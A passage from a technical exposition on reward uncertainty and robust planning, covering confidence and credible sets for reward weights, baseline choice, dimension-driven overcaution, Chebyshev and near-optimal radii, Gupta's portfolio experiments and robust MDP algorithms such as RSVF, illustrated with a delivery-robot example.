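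The accuracy of θ̂ depends on what the comparisons tested. Zhu and colleagues measure this with the matrix M, the average of xxᵀ over the n comparisons, which is large in directions where the options differed a lot. Their confidence set contains every θ that satisfies

√((θ − θ̂)ᵀ(M + λI)(θ − θ̂)) ≤ C·√((d + ln(1/ε))/(γ²n) + λB²)

Here B is an assumed upper limit on the length of θ*, λ is a small positive number chosen by the analyst, and C is a constant. γ measures the least information about the reward that a person's answer can provide. If she almost always prefers one option, another answer in its favor barely helps distinguish a reward difference of three units from one of six. If L is the maximum length of a feature vector, rewards can differ by up to 2LB, and the proof uses γ = 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)). The lemma is stated with LB in these exponents, but the argument needs 2LB.

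When the comparisons test every direction, λ can be zero. Setting Σ = M⁻¹/n then turns the set into an ellipsoid with radius

r = (C/γ)·√(d + ln(1/ε)).

The number of comparisons affects only Σ, and quadrupling it halves the width of the set. The number of features affects r itself, which grows by a factor of 2.8 when the number of features goes from 10 to 100 at ε = 5%. With 10 features, lowering ε from 5% to 0.1% increases r by only 14%. The assumed range of rewards can matter most, because 1/γ is 9.5 if rewards differ by at most 2 units, 57 if by at most 4, and 405 if by at most 6.

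Zhu and colleagues leave C unspecified. This is enough to prove how fast the error shrinks, but an agent cannot construct a set from it. Keeping track of the constants in their proof, and using the fact that the noise in each answer has a range of 1, gives a usable radius when λ = 0:

r = (1/γ)·√(d + 2√(d·ln(1/ε)) + 2 ln(1/ε)).

The result is very cautious. Suppose a designer repeatedly compares two routes that differ by one hour on the unfamiliar ground, and the weight of that hour is known to lie between −2 and 2. Estimating the weight to within 0.5 at 95% confidence requires about 3,800 comparisons under this formula. The usual large-sample approximation, which treats θ̂ as normal around the true weight, requires about 60 if she is indifferent between the routes and about 150 if the weight is at either end of the range. In practice someone would probably use the large-sample radius or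 treat C as a number to tune. Using the large-sample radius makes the guarantee approximate, and tuning C removes it unless the tuning includes a separate check of coverage.

If no comparison involves lava, M is zero in the lava direction, and without λ the ellipsoid would be infinitely long in that direction. With λ, it extends at least C·B from the estimate, however large n is. The width for lava then comes from the assumed limit B rather than from evidence about what the designer wants.

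### What the evidence leaves undetermined

Even a correctly computed radius is of little use until the reward has a fixed zero point and unit. In the Bradley–Terry model, choice probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so adding a constant, such as 100, to every option's reward leaves them unchanged. Comparison data therefore cannot determine the constant. If the set includes every possible constant, including arbitrarily large negative ones, every policy's worst-case reward is unbounded below.

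Inverse reward design has the same gap. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding a constant vector to all features in the training environment leaves their posterior unchanged. They consider this an advantage for inference, since a reward function that makes everything better doesn't help the agent decide what to do.

The reward's unit is a separate problem, because comparisons determine it only relative to the person's noise. Analysts sometimes divide all rewards by a temperature, which Zhu and colleagues fix at 1. Without a fixed temperature, comparisons could not distinguish a careful person who cares little about the ground from a careless person who cares a lot. Inverse reward design likewise relies on an assumed competence β, because the designer's choices depend only on the product of β and the true weights.

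Demonstrations from a perfectly rational expert don't determine the scale of the reward, because behaviour that is optimal for θ is also optimal for 1,000θ. This is why the set needs a limit on the magnitude of its rewards.

An agent that maximises expected return under one reward function can ignore its scale, but a worst-case planner cannot, because it compares returns across reward functions. For example, the delivery robot might consider two candidate reward functions, the first giving the unfamiliar ground a weight of −1.5 and the second giving it 0. Policy A earns 4 under the first and 10 under the second, while B earns 5.5 and 7, so the robot picks B. Halving all the weights of the second candidate doesn't change how it ranks policies, but A now earns 5 under it and B earns 3.5. The worst-case values become 4 for A and 3.5 for B, so the robot picks A.

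Designers can fix the unit by giving one feature an agreed weight, as the example does for deliveries, or by fixing the length of θ or the level of noise. Zhu and colleagues limit the length of θ to B and require the weights to add up to zero. When every option has its own weight, the zero-sum requirement removes exactly the free constant. With general features, it may not remove the constant, which can come from a feature that all options share.

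### Subtracting a baseline

A more general solution is to choose a baseline policy with feature counts u₀ and score every policy by how much it improves on the baseline. Anything that adds the same amount to all returns then cancels, and the worst-case value over an ellipsoid becomes

(u − u₀)·μ − r√((u − u₀)ᵀΣ(u − u₀)).

The agent is penalised only for uncertainty about the difference in return between the chosen policy and the baseline, so the guarantee now applies to that difference. With probability 1 − ε, the chosen policy beats the baseline by at least the guaranteed value or, if that value is negative, trails it by no more than the value's magnitude.

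Zhu and colleagues subtract a reference vector v from an option's features so that features shared by all options can cancel. In their example, option 0 has features (1, 1) and option 1 has features (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the weight of the first feature, which they share, so without a reference the penalty for either option grows without limit as λ approaches zero. If v is the feature vector of option 1, the shared feature cancels and option 0's penalty is at most the radius.

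They remark that subtracting a constant reference vector doesn't change the resulting policy, but with their worst-case planner it can. Suppose that option 0 appears better by 0.5, λ is 0.01, and the right-hand side of the confidence set equals 1. Without a reference, the penalties for options 0 and 1 are 10.05 and 10.00, so option 0 wins by 0.45. With option 1 as the reference, option 0 scores 0.5 − 0.995 = −0.495 and option 1 scores zero, so option 1 wins. Without a reference, large uncertainty about the shared feature makes the two penalties nearly equal, so the uncertainty that distinguishes the options has little effect on the choice.

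The choice of baseline can therefore decide the policy, as the delivery robot showed earlier. At r = 1.96, its worst-case values are:

| Baseline | A | B | Do nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 2.16 | 5.04 | 0 | B |
| Policy A | 0 | −8.88 | −17.84 | A |
| Policy B | −2.88 | 0 | −8.96 | B |
| Best policy for each reward | −2.88 | −8.88 | −17.84 | A |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that an agent with two actions will take the baseline action unless the other is better under every reward in the set. If A is the baseline, the robot chooses it at any radius, even though A is the riskiest of the three. A larger set makes the robot safer only if the designer would be content to fall back on the baseline.

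The baselines tried for inverse reward design lead a very uncertain robot to fall back on different behaviours. If the initial state scores zero, the robot tries to stay where it is. If the baseline is the average features that the written reward produced in training, the robot tries to reproduce what it would have encountered there. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the baseline, so that the comparisons cover as much as possible of the difference between a good policy and the baseline. They also think their analysis gives a reason for penalising a language model when it moves away from its original behaviour, as OpenAI did when training InstructGPT.

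In the last row of the table, the baseline changes with the reward. It is the best policy the robot could have followed if that reward were the true one, and the shortfall from it is called regret. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took a related approach, subtracting a normalising constant that roughly adjusts for how much reward is available under each candidate. Petrik and colleagues argue for minimising regret directly, using its quantile under the posterior instead of an ambiguity set. At ε = 5%, the quantile is 1.94 for A and 7.94 for B, so this method also picks A. Petrik and colleagues show that penalising uncertainty can increase regret even in very simple problems, because an uncertain action may turn out to be much better than expected.

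Measured by regret, missing a pot of gold is as bad as an equally large loss in lava. This suits a designer who wants the robot to do well overall, but a designer who mainly fears an unforeseen disaster would rather compare the robot's performance with doing nothing, provided doing nothing is safe.

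## Why do standard sets become too cautious as reward features multiply?

When the posterior over the reward weights is normal, the radius of a 95% credible ellipsoid depends only on d, the number of uncertain weights, and grows roughly as the square root of d. The radius that gives a single policy a 95% return guarantee is 1.645 for any d.

| Uncertain weights d | Radius of the 95% credible ellipsoid | Radius for a 95% return guarantee | Chance that a policy's return is below its worst-case value over the credible ellipsoid |
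|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.645 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 2.45 | 1.645 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 4.28 | 1.645 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 11.15 | 1.645 | below 10⁻²⁸ |
| 1,000 | 32.8 | 1.645 | below 10⁻²³⁵ |

When a designer accepts a 5% failure rate and uses a credible ellipsoid, the actual failure rate is far below 5%. This extra caution makes the robot reject useful policies.

### Length and direction

Under a normal posterior, the true weights are θ* = μ + Σ^½z, where z has d independent standard normal entries. The squared length of z is a sum of d terms that each average 1, so the length is usually close to √d. For large d, the 95% credible ellipsoid has a radius of about √d + 1.16.

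The return of a policy with feature counts u depends on z only through (Σ^½u)·z, which equals the standard deviation of the return times the component of z along Σ^½u. That component is a standard normal variable regardless of the number of features, d. It falls below −1.645 with probability 5%, so an ellipsoid of radius 1.645 gives the policy a 95% return guarantee for any d.

With a hundred weights, a typical draw from the posterior is about 10 standard deviations from the mean because many small deviations add up. In any one direction, it is usually off by only about one. The worst-case calculation allows a reward function to be 11.15 standard deviations off in the one direction that hurts the policy most. Such a reward is extremely improbable, but the ellipsoid includes it because its total distance from the mean is ordinary.

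Lowering the credible level hardly helps. With a hundred weights, the radius is 11.65 at 99%, 11.15 at 95% and 9.97 at 50%. The designer would have to lower the credible level to about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁹ to bring the radius down to 1.645.

### The delivery robot with a hundred weights

In the delivery example, policy A makes ten deliveries and spends four hours on unfamiliar ground, while policy B makes seven and spends one hour there. Now suppose there are 99 more types of terrain that neither policy crosses, each with an independent and equally uncertain weight.

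| Set | Radius | A | B | Do nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% credible ellipsoid, 1 weight | 1.96 | 2.16 | 5.04 | 0 | B |
| 95% credible ellipsoid, 100 weights | 11.15 | −34.6 | −4.15 | 0 | Do nothing |
| 95% return guarantee, any number of weights | 1.645 | 3.42 | 5.36 | 0 | B |

The extra terrain has no effect on the return of either policy, and the robot knows as much about the original ground as before. But with the credible ellipsoid, the robot now does nothing. This starts at 35 uncertain weights, when the radius passes 7. The robot still does nothing with a 50% credible region, because B's worst-case value is −2.97.

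More data would reduce this caution, but the designer would need a lot of it. If the posterior variance is inversely proportional to the amount of data, the credible ellipsoid for a hundred weights needs about 46 times as much data as the smaller set to give a policy the same worst-case value, and the ellipsoid for ten weights needs about seven times as much.

### A small set rarely contains the true reward

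With ten weights, the ellipsoid of radius 1.645 has only about a 1.2% chance of containing the true reward. Yet each policy's return has a 95% chance of being at least its worst-case value over that ellipsoid.

Both can be true because the reward functions under which B earns at least its worst-case value extend well beyond the ellipsoid. They fill a half-space, the region on one side of a plane, and the ellipsoid touches that plane from inside. The half-space holds 95% of the posterior probability, with 1.2 percentage points inside the ellipsoid and 93.8 outside it. Another policy has a different plane, which touches the ellipsoid somewhere else, but its half-space also holds 95%.

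With a hundred weights, 95% of posterior draws are between 8.6 and 11.4 standard deviations from the mean, so a set of radius 1.645 contains almost none of them. The small set is a tool for calculating a lower bound on return, not a list of rewards the designer might have meant.

The 95% probability applies to each policy's bound separately. If ten policies each depend on a different independent weight, the probability that all ten bounds hold is only about 60%. But the robot runs just one policy, and under the posterior that policy's bound has a 5% chance of failing, even if the robot compared all ten before choosing. With a random list of posterior samples, the robot's choice could exploit sampling error, but the ellipsoid has no such error if the robot calculates the posterior mean and covariance accurately.

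### The smallest set that meets the guarantee

Gupta proves a general version of this result for decisions with uncertain constraints. Write a constraint as g(θ, x) ≤ 0, where x is the decision and θ the unknown parameter. A set Θ satisfies the posterior feasibility guarantee if

P(g(θ*, x) ≤ 0 | D) ≥ 1 − ε for every x with g(θ, x) ≤ 0 for all θ in Θ,

where D is the data. For rewards, the decision consists of a policy with feature counts u and a return t that the designer wants to count on. The constraint is t − u·θ ≤ 0, and the guarantee becomes the return guarantee.

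The theory requires g to be concave in θ, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. Many constraints in Gupta's field satisfy this, including limits on expected costs and on the probability of running out of stock. A policy's return is linear in the reward weights, and every linear function is concave, so the condition holds exactly for rewards. Petrik and colleagues point out that it fails for regret because regret involves a maximum over actions.

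The proof uses the support function of a set,

h(v) = max over θ in Θ of v·θ,

which measures how far the set extends in direction v. A policy's worst-case value is −h(−u). Gupta shows that a closed, convex set meets the guarantee for all concave constraints exactly when

P(v·θ* ≤ h(v) | D) ≥ 1 − ε for every direction v.

The argument has four steps:

1. Linear constraints are concave, so a set that works for all concave constraints must satisfy this condition.
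2. For the converse, take a concave g and a decision x that is safe for every θ in Θ. For any t > 0, the parameters with g(θ, x) ≥ t form a convex region that does not meet Θ.
3. A plane separates this region from Θ. In the direction v perpendicular to the plane, the whole region lies beyond h(v), so its probability is at most ε.
4. Letting t shrink to zero shows that the decision violates its constraint with probability at most ε.

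For a general concave constraint, the harmful region may fill only part of the space beyond the plane, so the true failure rate can be lower than the proof's bound. But for a policy's return, the harmful region is itself a half-space, so this step does not overstate the failure rate.

The condition also limits how small the set can be. In each direction v, h(v) must be at least the value at risk, which is the value that v·θ* stays below with probability 1 − ε. If the value at risk is a convex function of v, it is the support function of exactly one closed convex set. This set lies inside every other convex set that meets the guarantee, because one closed convex set lies inside another exactly when its support function is nowhere larger. Gupta calls this smallest set Bayesian optimal.

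For a normal posterior and ε = 5%, the value at risk in direction v is v·μ + 1.645√(vᵀΣv). This function is convex and is the support function of the ellipsoid of radius 1.645. That ellipsoid is therefore the smallest convex set with a 95% return guarantee for every policy. An agent that plans for the worst reward function in the ellipsoid also picks the policy with the highest value at risk.

Other posteriors may have no smallest set. Suppose two unfamiliar terrains each have, independently, a 4% chance of a weight of −5 and otherwise a weight of 0. An hour on either terrain is harmless with probability 96%, so its value at risk at ε = 5% is 0. A route with half an hour on each has a 7.8% chance of including at least one harmful terrain, so its value at risk is −2.5.

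A designer could meet the guarantee with a set in which only the first terrain may be harmful, with weights from (0, 0) to (−5, 0), or with a set in which only the second may be harmful. Each set gives every policy a valid bound, but the only reward they share is (0, 0). That reward alone gives the mixed route a bound of 0, which fails 7.8% of the time, so no set that meets the guarantee fits inside both.

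With plenty of data the problem disappears, because the posterior approaches a normal distribution under the conditions of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Gupta proves that the ellipsoid of radius 1.645 is then optimal up to an arbitrarily small margin. If the designer enlarges it by 1%, say, it meets the guarantee, and if she shrinks it by 1%, it fits inside every other convex set that does. Each of these holds with a probability that approaches one as the data grow. The result doesn't help with weights that the data never test, such as lava's.

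### Every credible region is too large somewhere

Gupta shows that no shape of credible region, ellipsoid or otherwise, avoids the problem altogether. In a hundred dimensions, an ellipsoid with a radius below 11.15 holds less than 95% of the posterior, so no 95% credible region can fit inside one. Every 95% credible region must therefore reach about 6.8 times as far from the centre as the optimal set in at least one direction. The ratio grows in proportion to √d, and Gupta proves the same growth for frequentist confidence sets in large samples. Lobo and colleagues have a similar theorem for transition probabilities.

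The set's shape determines which policies get low worst-case values. Suppose the designer replaces the ellipsoid with a box that limits each of the hundred independent weights separately. To contain 95% of the posterior, the box must extend 3.47 standard deviations in each direction. Policy B relies on one uncertain weight, so its worst-case value is 7 − 3.47 = 3.53, and the robot makes its deliveries.

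Another route makes the same seven deliveries but spends a tenth of an hour on each of the hundred terrains. Its return has the same mean and standard deviation as B's, but the box allows all hundred weights to be bad at once. Its worst-case value under the box drops to −27.7, compared with −4.15 under the credible ellipsoid and 5.36 under the optimal set. The box therefore penalises this route far more than B, which concentrates the same risk on fewer terrains.

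Sets with full coverage are still in use. *Bayesian distributionally robust variational inequalities* (2025) requires its set to contain the true parameter with probability 1 − α, where α is the allowed failure rate. The set is defined over a fixed number of mixture weights, so its dimension doesn't grow with the sample, as it would if the set were defined over the probabilities of all observed data points.

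Frequentist work has also moved away from coverage. *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2016) considers a set of probability distributions over the observed data points. It takes the set's radius from a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, although a set that covers k unknown probabilities needs k − 1 degrees. Coverage of the true distribution can then be as low as zero, and the paper notes that the usual reasoning from coverage cannot explain how the set performs.

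### A radius for any posterior

The 1.645 radius relies on the posterior being normal. With little data or a lopsided prior, the agent needs a radius that works for other posteriors. Gupta obtains one from the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which requires only the posterior's mean and covariance.

Let s be the standard deviation of a policy's return, and let Y be the amount by which the return falls below its mean. Y has mean 0 and variance s². For any k > 0 and c ≥ 0, Markov's inequality gives

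P(Y ≥ ks) ≤ P((Y + c)² ≥ (ks + c)²) ≤ (s² + c²)/(ks + c)².

The bound is lowest at c = s/k, where it equals 1/(1 + k²). Setting this equal to ε gives

k = √((1 − ε)/ε),

which is √19 = 4.36 at ε = 5%. An ellipsoid with this radius gives every policy a 95% return guarantee, whatever the shape of the posterior and however many weights there are. With a hundred weights, the robot's worst-case value for B is 2.64, so it still makes the deliveries.

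At the 5% level, the Chebyshev radius is smaller than the chi-squared radius from d = 11 on, because the chi-squared radius rises from 4.28 for ten weights to 4.44 for eleven. This comparison favours the credible ellipsoid, because the chi-squared radius is valid only for normal posteriors. For any posterior with an invertible covariance matrix, the mean squared distance from the centre, in posterior standard deviations, is exactly d. Markov's inequality then gives a credible ellipsoid of radius √(d/ε) without assuming normality, which is 44.7 for a hundred weights at the 5% level.

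The Chebyshev radius cannot be smaller without further assumptions. If the unfamiliar ground has a weight of −5 with probability p and otherwise 0, the lower end of the Chebyshev interval with ε = p is exactly −5. If a designer used a slightly smaller radius for ε = 5% and p were just above 5%, the interval would stop short of −5, and B's true return would fall below its worst-case value more than 5% of the time.

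Petrik and colleagues also give a smaller radius for sub-Gaussian posteriors, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with a stated covariance. This radius is √(2 ln(1/ε)), or 2.45 at ε = 5%, again for any number of weights. The stated covariance may need to be larger than the posterior's own.

| ε | Normal posterior | Sub-Gaussian posterior | Any posterior | Chebyshev radius is below the chi-squared radius from |
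|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 2.15 | 3.00 | d = 5 |
| 5% | 1.645 | 2.45 | 4.36 | d = 11 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 3.03 | 9.95 | d = 69 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 3.72 | 31.6 | about d = 865 |

Gupta calls a set near-optimal if, as data accumulate, it is larger than the optimal set by at most a constant factor that doesn't depend on d. The Chebyshev ellipsoid qualifies, but its factor grows as ε shrinks, from 2.65 at ε = 5% to 4.28 at 1% and 10.23 at 0.1%, and Gupta advises against this kind of set when ε is small. The ellipsoid can also be much safer than the designer asked for. If the posterior is normal, a bound with a nominal failure rate of 5% fails about once in 150,000 times.

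### Gupta's portfolio experiments

Gupta tested near-optimal sets on investment decisions where the unknown parameter is a list of probabilities for d known market outcomes. The posterior is then a Dirichlet distribution, the standard choice for unknown probabilities. One near-optimal set comes from the Chebyshev bound. Another measures distance by relative entropy and is based on the specific form of the Dirichlet distribution, which brings it within a factor of 1.49 of the optimal set at ε = 5%. Gupta compared both with sets of the same shapes but with the larger radius used for confidence regions. At ε = 5%, that radius is 2.60 times the optimal one for d = 10 and 3.41 times for d = 20.

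The investor divides money among 12 industry portfolios to maximise expected return, subject to a limit on the average loss in the worst 10% of months. In the first simulation, the true distribution gave equal probability to each of 72 months between 2008 and 2014, and the limit was 3%. Gupta set ε to 10% and drew 1,000 datasets of each of various sizes from this distribution.

With 100 observations, the confidence-region sets led the investor to hold nothing in every run. With 300, this still happened in 51% of runs for the Chebyshev-shaped set and 81% for the relative-entropy set. The problem disappeared at about 700 observations. The near-optimal sets never led to an empty portfolio, and their portfolios stayed within the loss limit in at least 90% of runs, as intended. An investor who relied only on the observed frequencies exceeded the limit about half the time, even with a lot of data.

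In another simulation, Gupta held the number of observations at 300 and varied d, the number of possible outcomes. As d approached 100, the investor using confidence-region sets again held nothing, while the one using near-optimal sets earned returns fairly close to those of the investor who trusted the frequencies.

The last test used real returns from March 1998 to December 2014. Each month, the investor chose a portfolio based on the previous 36 months, with a loss limit of 6%.

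| Method | Average monthly return | Average loss in the worst 10% of months |
|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal, Chebyshev | 0.40% | 4.93% |
| Near-optimal, relative entropy | 0.41% | 5.95% |
| Confidence region, Chebyshev shape | −0.02% | 0.09% |
| Confidence region, relative entropy | −0.04% | 0.05% |
| Trusting observed frequencies | 0.52% | 8.72% |
| Equal split | 0.59% | 7.94% |

The strategies based on the two near-optimal sets stayed within the 6% limit and made money. Those based on the confidence-region sets were so cautious that they rarely invested, and Gupta had chosen 6% because they would never have invested under any lower limit. The strategies based on near-optimal sets also stayed out of the market at times, for example between 2002 and 2005, and so missed some of the gains in strong markets.

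The historical test is demanding because real returns are not independent draws from the previous 36 months. It also covers only one historical period, and the relative-entropy set's result of 5.95% leaves little margin. The simulations give stronger evidence that the excess grows with d. None of the experiments involves rewards, but the mechanism is the same because a portfolio's expected return is linear in the unknown probabilities. Gupta's size comparisons are least reliable with very few data. In one simulation with 15 outcomes and fewer than 20 observations, the near-optimal relative-entropy set was larger in some directions than one of the confidence-region sets.

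Petrik and colleagues tested the algorithm with radius √(5d ln(1/ε)), mentioned earlier, on uncertain rewards. It penalises each action by 24 standard deviations when there are 50 weights and ε = 10%. It did worse than choosing the action with the highest posterior mean, and they found no smaller or larger penalty that did better. However, they measured regret, which counts missed opportunities as losses, so the result doesn't show that the penalty is too large for a designer who wants a guaranteed return.

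### When there are fewer dimensions than features

In Gupta's theorems, the excess depends on the dimension of the space in which the parameter can vary, so it can be smaller than the number of features suggests. If a designer is certain that all 20 kinds of mud on her robot's maps have the same weight, the 20 features add only one dimension. The credible ellipsoid then needs a radius of 1.96, for one weight, instead of 5.60, for 20.

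The available policies can also reduce the dimension. If gravel and dust always occur together in equal amounts, every policy's return depends only on the sum of their weights. The agent can build its credible region for only the combinations of weights that affect some policy's return. In the example with a hundred terrains, A and B depend on only one uncertain weight. A designer who notices this can go back to a radius of 1.96, and the robot will choose B. This is harder when the robot can plan routes across all hundred terrains, because every weight then affects some policy's return.

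The standard ellipsoid keeps the same radius even when the weights are strongly correlated. The radius is measured in posterior standard deviations, so a direction with very little uncertainty adds as much to it as one with a lot. Suppose a hundred weights are so strongly correlated that the posterior standard deviation is 1 in three directions and 0.01 in the other 97. The 95% radius is still 11.15, and a policy whose return varies only along one of the first three directions still has a worst-case return 11.15 below its mean.

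The designer has to change the shape of the set to benefit from the correlation. She can allow a 2.5% chance of missing the true reward in the three main directions and 2.5% in the other 97. The first part then has a radius of 3.06. The second has a radius of 11.2 standard deviations, but the standard deviations in those directions are so small that this part extends only 0.11 from the centre. The combined region covers the true reward with at least 95% probability, and the same policy loses 3.06 instead of 11.15. The optimal set gives a loss of 1.645 and doesn't require the designer to split the directions.

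Gupta recommends reducing the number of features beforehand when a problem doesn't allow the smaller sets. For rewards, this is safest for features whose weights the evidence has already settled. Dropping an untested feature such as lava means assuming its weight. Each independent, untested feature adds a full dimension to the credible region, and the robot most needs to be cautious about these features.

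## Which tighter constructions does robust MDP research offer?

When the posterior over the reward weights is normal, the ellipsoid of radius 1.645 gives every policy its exact value at risk (VaR) at the 5% level. The agent still has to find the policy with the highest VaR, and many posteriors are not normal. Robust MDP researchers have proposed several methods that are less cautious than planning with a standard credible region, most of them for uncertain transition probabilities. When the rewards are uncertain, some of these methods become simpler and others unnecessary.

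### Maximising the value at risk directly

The goal of finding the policy with the highest VaR is known as the percentile criterion. For normally distributed rewards, Delage and Mannor (2010) reduced it to a second-order cone program. With reward features, the program works as follows:

1. For each state s and action a, let x(s, a) ≥ 0 be the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The visits to any state s′ must equal the visits that start there plus the discounted visits that arrive from the previous step:

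   Σₐ x(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a),

   where p₀ is the distribution over starting states and P holds the transition probabilities.
2. Compute the feature counts u = Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) φ(s), which are linear in x.
3. Choose x to maximise u·μ − 1.645√(uᵀΣu).
4. In state s, take action a with probability x(s, a) / Σₐ′ x(s, a′).

The square root is convex in u, so the objective is concave and any local maximum is a global one. This holds for any ε up to 50%. Above that, the normal quantile is negative, so the agent treats uncertainty as a bonus and the problem is no longer convex.

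The solution may randomise, which can raise the guarantee considerably. The earlier robot has ten routes, each spending an hour on its own type of unfamiliar ground. If every route makes seven deliveries, any single route has a VaR of 5.36. If the robot picks a route at random each day, the standard deviation of its expected return falls to 1/√10 and the VaR rises to 6.48. This guarantee applies to the average over the robot's random choices, so if one type of ground turns out to be terrible, the robot will still cross it one day in ten.

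When transition probabilities are uncertain, they appear in the constraints of step 1, so the agent no longer knows how often a policy visits each state. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2021) cites Delage and Mannor for the result that maximising VaR is then NP-hard. The next three methods replace this problem with an easier one. An agent with a normal posterior over rewards and a known environment doesn't need them, because it can solve the cone program.

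### Fitting the set to one policy

Petrik and Russell give two reasons why a confidence region is larger than the agent needs. Written for rewards, the argument compares three conditions on the set Θ:

- P(min over Θ of u·θ ≤ u·θ* for every u | D) ≥ 1 − ε
- P(min over Θ of u·θ ≤ u·θ* | D) ≥ 1 − ε, for every u
- P(min over Θ of û·θ ≤ û·θ* | D) ≥ 1 − ε, for the feature counts û of the policy that the agent runs

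For closed convex sets, the first condition amounts to coverage. It protects the agent even if someone who knows the true reward chooses the policy. The agent chooses its policy from the data alone, so the second condition is enough. Because the agent runs only one policy, the third is also enough.

With a hundred weights and a normal posterior, moving from the first condition to the second shrinks the ellipsoid's radius from 11.15 to 1.645. Moving to the third can shrink the set to a single point, but the chosen policy's guarantee stays the same because the smaller ellipsoid already gives that policy's exact VaR.

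The third condition does help with lopsided posteriors. In the earlier example, two terrains each have, independently, a 4% chance of a weight of −5 and are otherwise harmless. Half an hour on each has a VaR of −2.5, so a convex set that works for every policy must contain weights that add up to −5 or less. The set's worst case for an hour on at least one of the terrains is therefore −2.5 or lower, although an hour on either has a VaR of 0. A set fitted to a route that crosses only one terrain can give that route a worst case of 0.

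The difficulty is that the best policy depends on the set and the set depends on the policy. Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), alternates between the two. A value function gives the expected return from each state onwards, and for uncertain transitions it plays the role that feature counts play for rewards. The steps are:

1. Put an initial value function on a list.
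2. For each state and action, and each value function on the list, use posterior samples to find the VaR of the next state's value. Each state–action pair may fail with probability ε divided by the number of pairs.
3. For each pair, find the smallest ball of transition probabilities that includes, for every value function on the list, at least one member whose expected next value is at or below this VaR. One such member is enough, because the worst case over the ball can only be lower.
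4. Plan for the worst case over the balls, which gives a new policy and value function.
5. If the balls also pass the test in step 3 for the new value function, stop. Otherwise, add it to the list and return to step 2.

The loop may never end, so Petrik and Russell suggest stopping after a fixed number of rounds and using ordinary credible sets wherever the test still fails.

The delivery robot example shows how the same idea works for rewards. The weight of the unfamiliar ground has a standard normal posterior, and the robot starts with policy A, which has the highest mean return. A's return is at or below its VaR of 3.42 when the weight is −1.645 or lower, so a set containing only −1.645 is sufficient. A lower weight would also be safe, but needlessly pessimistic. At −1.645, B earns 5.36, so the robot switches to B. The same weight also passes the test for B, so the loop stops.

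The test fails once we add the earlier policy with feature counts (7, −1), here called C. At a weight of −1.645, C appears to earn 8.645, so the robot picks it. The smallest interval that works for both A and C runs from −1.645 to 1.645, and over this interval B and C each have a worst-case value of 5.36. If the robot can choose between B and C by a fair coin toss, the uncertain weight cancels out and the expected return is 7.

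In the single-decision test described earlier, RSVF's guarantees failed about as often as the 5% target allows, while those from credible sets and Hoeffding sets never failed. In RiverSwim, a standard benchmark in which a swimmer tries to reach the far end of a river, RSVF gave much tighter guarantees than credible sets over 100 repetitions. Credible sets gave only slightly tighter guarantees than Hoeffding sets there, because the prior carried little information. However, no robust method's guarantee ever failed in RiverSwim or in a pest-control problem with a 90% target.

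RSVF is still too cautious when decisions follow one another, because it divides ε among all state–action pairs and assumes the worst case for each pair separately. Petrik and Russell expect relaxing the latter assumption to help.

### Reshaping a credible set

Behzadian and colleagues keep full coverage and change the shape of the set instead. Their measure is the span of a set along a vector z, which lists the value of moving to each possible next state:

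span = max of (p₁ − p₂)·z over all p₁ and p₂ in the set.

They prove that the guaranteed return falls short of the best achievable VaR by at most the largest span over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ. A set can therefore be large without weakening the guarantee much, as long as it is narrow in the direction that affects the return.

Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Solve the task with the posterior mean transition probabilities to get a first estimate of z.
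2. Find the size of an ordinary, evenly weighted ball that has the required coverage.
3. Choose weights for the ball's norm that minimise an upper bound on its span along z. If the ball limits the weighted sum of absolute errors, the best weight for next state i is proportional to |zᵢ − λ|, where λ is a central value such as the midpoint of the range of z. The ball then allows only small errors in the probabilities of unusually good or bad outcomes.
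4. Recompute the size, because reshaping may have pushed too much of the posterior outside the ball.

(The algorithm's pseudocode lists the weight formula in step 3 under the other norm, but the paper's bound and its cone program both give it for sums of absolute errors.)

Behzadian and colleagues tested five benchmark tasks at ε = 5% and measured how far the guarantee fell below the return expected under the mean model, as a fraction of that return. Reshaping reduced this loss by a factor of 2.8 on average. The loss fell from 0.77 to 0.12 for a pole balanced on a cart and from 0.60 to 0.25 in RiverSwim, but only from 0.97 to 0.90 in inventory management. With frequentist sets, reshaping reduced the loss by a factor of 1.6 on average.

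Reshaping a reward set for one policy can raise that policy's worst-case value to its VaR without reducing coverage. In the example with a hundred independent weights, policy B's worst-case value over the 95% credible ellipsoid is −4.15. A half-space that requires B's one uncertain weight to be at least −1.645 and leaves the other 99 unconstrained has the same coverage. B's worst-case value over that half-space is 5.36, which equals its VaR.

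This loosens the bounds for other policies, and any route that relies on an unrestricted weight has no lower bound at all. The agent therefore needs a good guess of its final policy before it chooses the shape. Behzadian and colleagues take their guess from the mean model, which could be a poor choice when the policy with the highest mean is also the riskiest. If that policy crosses gravel and the safest alternative crosses sand, the reshaped set will be narrow for gravel and wide for sand, and may steer the agent away from the safer route. They call the algorithm a heuristic for this reason, although its guarantee remains valid because they restore coverage at the end.

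### Value at risk at every step

Lobo and colleagues don't construct a set at all. They modify value iteration, the standard way to solve an MDP, in which an agent repeatedly updates its estimate of each state's value from its estimates for the next states. Their update is

new v(s) = max over a of VaR[ p(s, a)·(r(s, a) + γv) ],

where p(s, a) is the uncertain vector of transition probabilities and r(s, a) holds the known rewards. In practice, the agent draws transition models from the posterior, computes the one-step return of each action under every model, takes the chosen quantile, and keeps the best action. It repeats this until the values stop changing. Each update shrinks the distance between any two estimates by at least a factor of γ, so the values converge to a single solution.

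To guarantee the return with probability 1 − ε, the agent uses a failure probability of ε/S at each of the S states. A standard credible-set method divides ε by the larger number of state–action pairs.

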